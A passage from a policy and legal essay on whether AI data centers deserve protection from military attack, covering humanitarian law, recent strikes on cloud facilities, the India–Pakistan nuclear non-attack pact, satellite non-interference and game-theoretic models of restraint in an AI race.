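| Cultural property (Hague Convention, 1954) | It is of great importance to the cultural heritage of peoples | Military necessity imperatively requires an attack |

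A hospital that treats enemy soldiers keeps its protection, because treating them is medical work. A data center that held only hospital records could plausibly claim the same status, since Additional Protocol I counts blood transfusion centers and medical stores as medical units. But a permanent medical unit must serve only medical purposes, and a commercial cloud company sells space to anyone. The ICRC has published a recommendation that armies protect medical facilities "including the data they rely on." That would protect a hospital's files, but not necessarily a building where the hospital is one of hundreds of customers.

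Under an agreement in force since September 2023, Luxembourg must protect data centers used by the ICRC from interference, including by cyber means. As with hospitals, the protection depends on who uses the site and for what. But the agreement binds only Luxembourg, not a country that might want to attack the site.

Article 54's wording looks more promising because "such as" introduces its list of protected objects, leaving the list open to additions, whereas Article 56 uses the restrictive "namely." But the examples in Article 54 all concern food and water: crops, livestock, drinking water installations, and irrigation works. A data center that ran a city's waterworks might come close. Even then, the article forbids attacks meant to deny people the object's value as sustenance, and an attacker who wanted to destroy military files in the same building would have a different purpose. A data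 center that processes payments is further from the article's subject, although people who cannot pay may go hungry.

The rule has also failed to reliably protect the things it plainly covers. Michael Schmitt writes in Just Security's July 2026 primer that Iran has attacked desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets roughly 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Iran is not a party to the Protocol, but Schmitt and the ICRC regard the rule as generally part of customary law.

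The Hague Convention covers large libraries and archives as well as monuments, so a data center that stored a nation's digitized archives might qualify, though the price of its chips would not count. A 1999 protocol to the convention offers stronger protection to sites of the greatest importance for humanity, but only if the government that controls them declares that it will not use them for military purposes. A government could make such a declaration about a data center, but it would be hard to check because running military programs on the servers, unlike moving soldiers into a cathedral, would not be visible from outside.

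None of these rules protects an object for its economic value. Schmitt adds that calling an object "critical" or "essential" does not affect whether it is a military objective, because the definition sets no level of civilian importance above which an object becomes immune. Most data centers therefore depend on the ordinary rules for protection.

### When a data center becomes a military objective

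Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt apply those rules to the March strikes in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They write that the test is whether armed forces are using the particular building or will use it. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not settle that. A building where an army stores intelligence, plans operations or runs military AI contributes effectively to military action, but one that holds only the personnel files of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers does not.

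An attacker also may not bomb a data center merely because it once trained a model that the enemy now uses. This limit matters for Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic built part of its Claude model. American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that such a site could become a target if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example by fine-tuning how it classifies objects. On this reading, an AI data center could gain or lose its protection from one training run to the next.

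Two professors at the US Military Academy, Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, set a lower bar in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends. Servers with the right capabilities could also qualify as targets before any army has used them, especially if they are powerful enough to run battlefield simulations. They caution that nobody should presume a data center to be a target, and that each attack needs a good-faith judgment of the circumstances. Even so, their reading would expose most large AI data centers to attack, because the chips in them offer this kind of unusual computing power. That is hard to reconcile with both *Just Security* analyses, which hold that an attacker needs evidence of intended military use and that capability alone is too speculative.

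Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards carried out the March strikes "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting the enemy. The law requires an attacker to establish that role before striking, and to treat the building as civilian if doubt remains. No public evidence shows that any army was using the sites. According to Just Security's March analysis, the United States probably did not keep its most sensitive data there, because American rules generally require contractors to store government data in the United States or on its bases. It is more plausible that the United States ran AI in the Gulf, since a long distance between the computers and the fighting causes delays.

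Even a careful attacker would struggle to find out what a data center is being used for. Cloud companies move work between sites according to demand, and they keep the details secret for security and commercial reasons. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the companies themselves may not know what a given building supports. Buzatu argues that ignoring military work whenever civilians share the building would overlook a real contribution to the war, but that treating every such building as military would discard the presumption that doubtful objects are civilian. Applying Article 56 to a reactor doesn't raise this difficulty, because the hazard depends on fuel and cooling, which outsiders usually know a good deal about.

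Backups complicate the test further. Companies often keep copies of the same data at several sites, and lawyers disagree about how this affects the military advantage of destroying one of them:

- Alcala and Nasu, for the Lieber Institute, think the strike may then offer no definite advantage, in which case the building is not a military objective.
- Just Security's analysis holds that the advantage is still definite but smaller, so the attacker may cause less civilian harm to obtain it.
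- UNIDIR would assess the advantage without regard to backups.

Backups also weaken the case for special protection. A hospital that can switch to a copy of its records in another country faces little disruption if a missile hits the data center it normally uses.

### Which harms the attacker must count

Even if military use of one part makes the whole data center a military objective, lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality test must include damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel say the attacker can leave these servers out, at least where it cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The ICRC says the attacker must count any civilian parts it can identify. The attacker must also look for a narrower method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access or a strike on only the hall that holds the army's servers. Such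 a strike will often be impractical, because the explosion or a resulting fire is likely to damage the neighboring servers.

On either view, foreseeable indirect harm still counts, such as injury to patients when a clinic's systems go offline. Lawyers agree that inconvenience alone does not count, so losing access to a bank account matters only if it eventually leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. They have not settled whether a system failure without physical damage can itself count as harm. The ICRC stresses that such failures can cause severe suffering, and wants attackers to assess the harm to everyone who relies on a site for essential services.

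Service loss is therefore a weaker ground than radiation under the present rules, and the foreseeability requirement weakens it further. An attacker who cannot learn that a hospital uses a particular data center cannot foresee that an attack on it would kill patients. An operator could publish a list of the hospitals it serves, but the list would also help hackers and anyone who wanted to harm the hospitals.

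The law is also unclear about lost data. Treaties protect civilian "objects," but as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) points out, the definition in Additional Protocol I does not help determine whether something intangible is an object. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court uses the word without defining it. If data is an object, wiping a bank's records damages civilian property even if every server survives; otherwise, only damaged equipment and physical consequences count.

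The answer affects real losses of data. DIESL reports that six months after the March strikes, Amazon told customers it could not restore some of the data it had hosted in the Emirates. The ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) lists financial systems, social services and humanitarian aid among the activities that depend on intact data. But a broad definition could also give an army another reason to bomb a building that holds military data, because the data could itself be a lawful target, a possibility UNIDIR raises. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a hypothetical case written for lawyers by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, accordingly distinguishes data with a military use from essential civilian datasets.

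### A bank, a hospital and an army in one building

Suppose one building houses an army's system for choosing targets, a hospital's patient records and a bank's accounts. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes a similar mixture of hospitals and military targeting as a "dual-use trap." The building is a military objective because the army is using it now and destroying it would slow the army's attacks. The attacker must then decide which civilian harms to weigh against the military advantage.

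| Expected harm | Does it count for the United States and Israel? | Does it count for the ICRC? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian technicians die in the building | Yes | Yes |
| Patients die because doctors cannot see their records | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes, if foreseeable |
| The hospital's and bank's servers burn | No | Yes, if the attacker can identify them as civilian |
| The bank's records are lost | Probably not | Only if data is an object |
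| Customers cannot use their cards for a week | No | Not as mere inconvenience |
| Customers go hungry because they cannot pay | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes, if foreseeable |

The result depends heavily on backups. If the army can switch to another site within minutes but the hospital cannot, the attacker gains almost nothing and patients may die. Such a strike would probably be disproportionate on either view. If only the hospital has a backup, the army loses its system while patients stay safe, and the strike is much easier to justify. The attacker would still have to consider whether it could disable the army's system with a cyberattack instead.

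The first strike might also be lawful if the attacker could not have discovered that the hospital used the building. The bank's importance to the economy does not protect the building in any of these versions. Only the hunger that might follow if the bank failed and, on some views, the damage to its servers and records would weigh against the attack.

The army could have avoided the problem by using its own building. South Korea built a separate data center for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Where sharing is unavoidable, Just Security's analysis suggests that armies should at least keep their work off sites that hold health or banking data. Governments make many of these choices before a war starts, and *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) links them to the risks civilians later face.

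### Economic value as a reason to attack

If a large part of a country's economy depends on a few buildings, an enemy has a strong incentive to hit them. The war historian Phillips O'Brien writes in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (O'Brien, 2026) that the Ukrainian attacks on Yandex almost certainly show what armies will consider "an effective and legitimate strategic target from now on." He also expects attacks on data centers in conflicts short of war, as governments learn how much they rely on these facilities.

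Attackers often intend to cause service loss, but they usually don't want a radiation leak. An army that bombs a power station usually wants to cut off the electricity, and a leak would be an unwanted side effect. With a data center, service loss may be the whole purpose of the attack, so telling the attacker how many businesses depend on the building only confirms its value as a target. Yandex provides cloud hosting to more than 50,000 businesses, and DIESL describes its data centers as large single points of failure. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* raises the same concern about AI if much of a country's economic activity comes to depend on a few dozen very large campuses.

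Damaging an enemy's economy is not a sufficient legal reason for an attack. The advantage from an attack must be military, which excludes economic gain and general pressure on the enemy to give up. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies this rule to the Russian online retailer Wildberries, whose warehouses Ukraine struck in July 2026. Ukraine justified the strikes by saying the warehouses supplied drone parts. But an operation announced as part of the same campaign targeted the company's payment systems and contact centers, which had nothing to do with drone parts. This suggests that the target was the business as a whole.

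The rule is less firm in practice than in the textbooks. The United States already accepts attacks on industries that fund a war. A commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia went further and counted "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as an evident military advantage. Just Security's primer criticizes this reasoning for dropping the word "military" from the test. An attacker with economic motives may not need such arguments, because a data center that the enemy's army uses can be a military objective whatever else the attacker hopes to achieve. Large cloud companies often have military customers.

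### Whether the attacker also loses

Supporters of protection can reply that modern economies are connected, so an attacker may damage its own businesses or those of friendly countries by striking a data center. This argument applies even if the attacker does not care about enemy civilians, but only if it depends on the same data centers or on a country that uses them.

That dependence is missing in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud companies in the first months of the 2022 invasion, and its largest bank reportedly did the same. Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. DIESL concludes that Russia is probably more vulnerable. Ukraine could hit Yandex without losing services that its own government or banks relied on.

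Third countries did lose services. Taxi and food delivery apps failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and there were reports of similar trouble in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. Based on internet records of which company handles an organization's email, about 11 percent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan and 7 percent in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex in 2025. Governments of countries that rely on foreign data centers have a reason to object to attacks on them, much as a country has a reason to object to attacks on its neighbor's nuclear plants.

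But a country can end its dependence on a foreign data center, unlike its exposure to fallout. Since 2022, the use of Yandex appears to have fallen in every country the researchers tracked except Russia. If governments respond to the danger of war by moving their computing home or to an ally, they also remove the shared losses that might have restrained an attacker. The researchers also suggest, however, that countries may gain a strategic interest in the safety of the Nordic region as more of their companies' computing moves there.

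A proposal about bank data is a good test of the reply, because banks are more connected across borders than most businesses. In 2017 Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed that the G20 group of major economies agree not to manipulate the data and algorithms of financial institutions. The norm rests on shared economic interest and does not depend on a physical hazard. If one bank's records become unreliable, banks abroad may stop trusting its payments, and the damage can spread back to the country that caused it.

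There is some evidence that governments think this way. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 that American officials had planned a cyberattack on Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion. They dropped the plan because they feared the disruption would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps the United States. The officials held back because they were worried about losses to their own side, as the reply predicts.

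The restraint did not extend to Iran in 2026. On March 11 a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech cites a report that American or Israeli forces had apparently fired it. The site held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards, according to CSIS. The strike fits the logic behind the Carnegie proposal but does not directly test it, because the proposal concerned manipulated data, not bombed buildings. Sanctions had already cut Iran's banks off from much of the world's financial system, so the attackers had little reason to fear that the damage would spread to their own banks.

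An attacker's economic reason to spare an AI data center depends on who uses its models. If the attacker's own banks and factories use them, bombing the site would hurt the attacker too, just as corrupting a shared banking system would. Rivals that each run their economies on their own AI don't have this reason to spare each other's data centers.

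## The case for protection on strategic grounds

Rivals that each run their economies on their own AI could still leave each other's data centers alone for fear of the response. A country that bombs its rival's data centers may soon lose its own, or end up in a wider war that neither side wanted. Even a government that did not care about bystanders, such as people exposed to fallout, hospital patients or bank customers, could hold back if it expected to lose more from the response than it gained from the attack.

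Fear of retaliation can deter an attack only if the victim can identify the attacker and still hit something the attacker values. Even then, it may fail. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukraine struck Yandex's data centers in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, so the prospect of retaliation had not stopped Russia.

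Fear of a wider conflict has probably stopped other attacks. American officials debated preventive strikes on the nuclear weapons programs of the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, China in the mid-1960s and North Korea in the mid-1990s, and Soviet leaders considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in the late 1960s. None of these strikes took place. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, gives two reasons: leaders expected bombing to do only limited damage to the programs, and they feared a wider conflict. The first reason is separate from fear, and it would weaken if leaders expected an attack to do more damage.

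*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a country that fires missiles at a rival's AI data center risks nuclear escalation. It adds that strong defenses against hacking and other sabotage could make the situation less stable, because a country that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would then have only missiles to threaten it with.

### The fears that led India and Pakistan to a pact

In a *non-attack agreement*, states promise not to strike each other's listed or defined facilities. India and Pakistan have had one for their nuclear sites since 1988, which makes it the longest test of whether rivals can agree to such a promise.

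Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981 alarmed Pakistan, which was developing a nuclear program. Pakistan had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in 1971, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan worried most about its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. According to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024), Pakistan reportedly received intelligence in 1984 of a possible joint Indian and Israeli attack on Kahuta, and responded by displaying its new American F-16 fighters. India feared that Pakistan would use the F-16s to bomb Indian nuclear sites.

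Pakistan also threatened to retaliate. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in 1983, the head of its nuclear program, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that if India hit the nuclear sites in Islamabad, Pakistan would hit those in Mumbai. The following year President Zia-ul-Haq said that an Indian attack would lead to a larger war.

The tension began to ease on December 17, 1985, when Zia and the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, promised at a joint press conference not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The two governments turned the promise into a treaty over three rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988. During that time, a huge Indian army exercise, Brasstacks, revived Pakistani fears of an attack. The Reagan administration encouraged both governments to finish the talks, because it wanted them to cooperate while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and hoped that the treaty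 would lead to limits on their weapons programs.

According to Mehmood, the main dispute was over a clause that would have required regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India suspected that Pakistan would use the contacts to introduce mutual inspections, which Pakistan had long wanted. Pakistan denied this but gave up the clause. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on December 31, 1988, during a summit between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. It entered into force on January 27, 1991.

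### What the agreement covers

The agreement between India and Pakistan requires each country to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation or facility in the other. It covers power and research reactors; plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel; any other installation with fresh or used nuclear fuel; and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material. Neither country is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 56 does not bind them. The agreement is also stricter than Article 56.

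| | Article 56 | India–Pakistan agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites covered | Power stations only | Almost any site with nuclear material, including enrichment plants |
| Must an attack risk a dangerous release? | Yes | No |
| Exception for sites that support the military | Yes, under narrow conditions | None |
| Exchange of locations | None | Every January 1 |

The lack of a military exception matters because both countries were secretly working toward nuclear weapons, and enrichment plants can make material for bombs. Each government therefore promised not to attack sites that might help the other build bombs to use against its cities.

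India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear sites on January 1, 1992. On January 1, 2026, officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026).

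The 1999 lists, the only ones available to the public, give latitude and longitude in degrees and minutes, without seconds. Mehmood estimates that a site could be as far as three to six kilometers from its listed position. A circle with a six-kilometer radius covers about 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the coordinates of a nearby town. An army can use coordinates this rough to stay away from an area, but not to aim a missile.

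The agreement has outlasted several crises. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged air strikes in 2019. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India suspended the 1960 treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus, which had survived earlier wars, and in May the two countries attacked each other with aircraft and drones. But the fighting harmed no nuclear facilities, according to *What can we learn from South Asia's most under-appreciated nuclear safeguard?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The two countries made their next exchange of lists on schedule.

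### What the critics doubt

Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment calls the agreement "merely symbolic." Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, points out that it has no verification provisions and that analysts in both countries believe the lists are incomplete. Some suggest that each side has left out an enrichment plant. The agreement's definition of nuclear facilities does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons depots, which neither government would reveal to the other. Dalton expects that in an escalating war both armies would attack sites linked to nuclear weapons whether or not the agreement covered them.

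Mehmood replies that incomplete lists do not break the agreement, because its text lets each government decide what to declare. Mehmood may be right about the text, but concedes much of Dalton's point. If governments list only the sites they choose to, the lists are little evidence of whether either side would refrain from attacking the sites it most wants to destroy. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* adds that the agreement has no compliance measures and that it is unclear which facilities the governments must list.

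Another critic, the political scientist Julian Spencer-Churchill, argues that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Two good answers are that the lists give only rough coordinates and that governments can leave out their most secret sites.

It is hard to tell whether the agreement has changed anything, because both countries now have nuclear weapons and each might spare the other's nuclear sites without having promised to. Mehmood found no verified account of either country planning to attack the other's sites since 1988, but notes that war plans are secret. He also argues that the agreement lets both armies spend less on air defenses around nuclear sites and makes accidental attacks less likely, because commanders can mark the listed areas as off limits. He presents much of this as presumption, since outsiders cannot inspect the plans.

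Events in May 1998 give some support to each side. Hours before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan warned India about the consequences of attacking its nuclear sites, after intelligence reports of a joint strike by India and Israel. The two countries' ten-year-old agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites had evidently not removed Pakistan's fear. But the agreement did give India a quick and specific way to reassure Pakistan during the crisis, and India responded by publicly reaffirming its commitment to it.

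### How much of the restraint depends on radiation

Some features of the agreement suggest that strategic reasons alone were enough to justify protection. Kahuta, the site that caused the most alarm, was an enrichment plant, and bombing such a plant may contaminate little beyond the site, as at Natanz in 2025. Pakistan nevertheless regarded any attack on Kahuta as a reason for war, and the agreement protects enrichment plants on the same terms as reactors.

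But the threatened retaliation was more dangerous than the original attack would have been, because the plant India might have attacked posed a small radiation hazard and the nuclear sites in Mumbai posed a much larger one. The Mumbai sites included research reactors beside one of India's largest cities. According to one account that Mehmood reports, India held back because it could not be sure of destroying Pakistan's whole nuclear program without suffering strikes in return, and without widespread contamination around both Islamabad and Mumbai. If that account is correct, India feared retaliation partly because of the radiation it could release.

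Supporters of the agreement also stress this hazard. Akhtar and Neog write that the agreement's purpose was to protect civilians from fallout. The NTI article attributes the agreement's survival to strategic self-interest, but the interest it describes is in avoiding catastrophic fallout on both sides of the border. The agreement therefore does not show that the two governments would have signed it if none of the sites had been dangerous.

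India later proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets, which pose no radiation hazard. It did so in January 1994 and again in October 1998, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan declined both times. Its forces were much weaker than India's, and the threat to destroy valuable targets in India helped make up for this. In 1994 Pakistan offered to consider the idea if India also pulled back troops, missiles and long-range aircraft, which India would not do.

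The proposals mainly concerned nuclear attacks and included whole cities, so they are an imperfect guide to how governments would treat a pact on data centers. Still, Pakistan's reasoning could easily apply to AI. A country that is behind may have a strategic reason to refuse protection, because the threat to its rival's most valuable computers is one of its few advantages. Dalton does want to broaden the agreement, but his example is large dams, because breaching one could also cause a humanitarian disaster. Data centers largely lack this kind of collateral hazard.

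### The promise not to interfere with satellites

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a cleaner precedent, because it protected spy satellites for reasons unrelated to radiation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972 to limit defenses against nuclear missiles. Each country had to be able to check that the other was complying, but neither would accept inspectors on its territory. In Article XII they therefore promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification," chiefly spy satellites, which could photograph missile sites from orbit. A parallel agreement on offensive missiles contained the same promise.

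The United States and the Soviet Union protected spy satellites because of the information the satellites gathered, even though destroying one would have harmed almost nobody on the ground. A side that attacked the other's satellites could expect to lose its own, and its rival might take the attack as the start of a nuclear war. Each side also had some interest in letting the other watch, because a government that could count its rival's missiles had less reason to assume the worst and build more of its own.

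The promise covered only satellites that were lawfully checking compliance with the treaty, and it did not ban weapons that could destroy them. The Soviet Union had already tested such weapons on its own satellites, and it resumed testing in 1976. The two countries repeated the promise in later arms control treaties, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Neither is known to have destroyed one of the other's satellites, although the fear of nuclear war might have prevented that even without the promise.

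More recent pledges about satellites depend on a physical hazard. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The following April, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all governments to make the same promise.

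Debris can stay in orbit for years and hit anyone's satellites, including those of the country that fired the missile. Space debris is therefore a collateral hazard, much like fallout. The recent pledges cover only tests that create debris, not jamming or hacking, though either could stop a satellite from working. The 1972 promise covered interference of any kind because the two governments wanted the satellites to keep working.

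The 1972 promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites is the better model for data centers, which also matter for what they do. But it depended on a mutual benefit that most AI data centers do not provide. American satellites reassured Washington about Soviet missiles, which was useful to Moscow as well. An American data center that trains a more powerful model offers China no similar benefit. The closest equivalent would be the equipment used to monitor an agreement on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Governments could promise not to interfere with that monitoring for the same reasons as in 1972, but this would protect the monitoring equipment and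 not necessarily the data centers.

### When fear of retaliation is enough

A simple game makes the strategic argument more exact. In each round, two countries each decide whether to attack the other's data centers or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, and each is what one country gets in one round.

| | The rival holds back | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 5 | 1 |

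In a single round, a country does better by attacking, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival attacks. Both countries therefore attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose each country holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. This threat matters more when the *discount factor*, δ, is higher. The discount factor is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now, and it is low if a government is impatient or thinks the rivalry may end soon.

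A country that always holds back gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A country that attacks gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the governments value the future as much as the present, they need at least a 50% chance of another round.

Now suppose that every attack also does 3 units of harm to the attacker, as it might if fallout drifted back over the attacker's territory. Attacking is then worth 2 if the rival holds back and −2 if the rival also attacks. Holding back is worth 3 and 0 in the same two situations, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does, even in a single round. The country does not have to fear retaliation, trust its rival or expect to meet it again. The main advantage of radiological spillover as a ground for restraint is that a government that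 would suffer from its own attack has a reason to hold back even if nobody finds out who was responsible.

Without the spillover, the result depends heavily on how much a successful attack is worth. If the prize rises from 5 to 20, holding back requires

δ ≥ (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) ≈ 0.89

If governments value the future as much as the present, the chance that the rivalry ends after any given round could be at most about one in ten.

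| Situation | Attack alone | Both hold back | Both attack | Lowest δ for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prize | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary prize, spillover costs 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Large prize | 20 | 3 | 1 | about 0.89 |
| Large prize, spillover costs 3 | 17 | 3 | −2 | about 0.74 |

As the last row shows, a reactor is also worth attacking in a single round if the prize is large enough. Spillover still makes restraint easier, but governments again hold back only if they also fear retaliation.

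The game assumes that each country detects an attack at once and knows who was behind it, which is realistic for a missile but much less so for a cyberattack or an unexplained fire. It also assumes that the threat to attack forever is believable, even though carrying it out would hurt both countries. A milder threat would be more believable but would deter less.

### A race with a decisive prize

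The strategic case is weakest if one country thinks that winning the race to build very powerful AI would give it a permanent advantage. The prize would be large, and winning it might also leave the loser unable to retaliate. Suppose a successful attack in the game brought 5 in every round from then on because the rival could never strike back. The attacker would get 5/(1 − δ), which is more than 3/(1 − δ) for any discount factor δ, so fear of retaliation could not deter even very patient governments.

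*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The paper first considers a nuclear standoff. Let *V* be the value of winning, *π* the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the other costs of acting. A first strike is worth launching only if *V* is more than

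V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

For example, if *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is worth launching only for a prize above 102. If the chance is one in ten, the prize has to exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the peace by making *π* small. In the paper's model of the AGI race, by contrast, no second strike is credible, so *D* does not affect the decision, and doubling the expected harm from a disaster would not make either country more willing to wait.

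The model covers the decision to deploy AGI, not the decision to bomb a data center. A country whose data centers had been destroyed could still have a nuclear arsenal, so an attacker would have to fear nuclear retaliation unless its own AI could neutralize those weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that AI may never be able to shift the balance of power that much. But they argue that if American AI development looks threatening enough to an adversary, the risk of extreme preventive action may rise even if the fear is mistaken.

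The country behind in the race has the strongest reason to attack. In the simple game, holding back brings 3 in every round, but a country that expects to lose the race cannot count on getting 3 in later rounds. If its rival will win next round and leave it with nothing from then on, holding back is worth only 3 in total. Attacking is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, so it is better at any discount factor.

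*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect of being behind, in a game about cutting corners on safety. In each round, two players each chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The underlying model has an ordinary prize of 4 per round and a final race prize of 100. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.8. In the invented game above, 0.8 would sustain restraint with a prize of 5 but not with a prize of 20. Players in the experiment could not attack each other, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a country that is behind would attack.

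An agreement on AI is also more likely to survive such pressure if each side would notice cheating quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the choice between complying and cheating by giving the agreement a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0 for both countries. Suppose that winning the race is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side is slow to notice and the cheater wins 90 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, which is more than the agreement is worth. If the other side notices almost at once and each side is equally likely to win, cheating is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, and the agreement holds. But if winning is worth 5, cheating is worth more than the agreement even when the other side notices immediately.

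In this model, the catastrophe endangers both countries, as fallout from a reactor would. But an attack on a reactor causes the fallout, while the danger from AI comes from letting the race continue, so a government that takes that danger seriously may see bombing its rival's data center as the safer choice.

### Proposals for AI data centers

No government appears to have publicly proposed a non-attack agreement for AI data centers. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to resume official talks on AI, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

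Researchers have come closer, though mostly as part of plans that rely on the threat of attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea of deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It also recommends that governments distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones. Coordination could then make governments less likely to attack data centers that only run AI services for consumers. This protection would be partial, and it would depend on inspections or other evidence of what a site was doing. It would be difficult to apply to data centers that both serve customers and train new models, since their owners could shift chips from one job to the other.

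*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a pact under which governments would not build secret or hardened data centers, such as ones in bunkers or on submarines, so that rivals could see AI projects and sabotage them if necessary. This is almost the opposite of protecting data centers, but it could still reduce one motive for attack, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to strike on a guess.

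Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce the danger by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. This directly addresses the fear behind a preventive attack and does not require a treaty. But the adversary would have to believe that the United States would still keep its promise once it had the power to break it.

A pact modeled on the one between India and Pakistan would have to define the sites it covers. The India-Pakistan definition depends largely on whether a site contains nuclear material. A pact for AI might instead set a minimum number of chips or amount of electrical power, which governments would have to keep revising as chips improved. Exchanging lists of sites would be easier, since satellites can already find the largest AI data centers. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training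 across many locations will eventually let developers advance AI without large sites. An attacker would then also have less to gain from bombing one.

The pact would also have to hold when one side believed its rival was about to win. India and Pakistan's agreement has not faced that situation. When they signed it, neither could be confident of eliminating the other's nuclear program or expect one successful raid to settle the rivalry for good.

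## The case for leaving AI data centers open to attack

Some researchers think governments should not bind themselves to spare a rival's data centers if that rival is close to building AI that could overpower every other country or that nobody could control. Pacts between rivals are hardest to keep when one side is about to win, and keeping this one would rule out one of the few ways to stop the rival. On this view, a norm against attacking data centers would do harm because it would shelter the most dangerous AI projects along with the harmless ones.

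### The threat behind MAIM

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They worried about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If only one country had it, that country might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless, and a country that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

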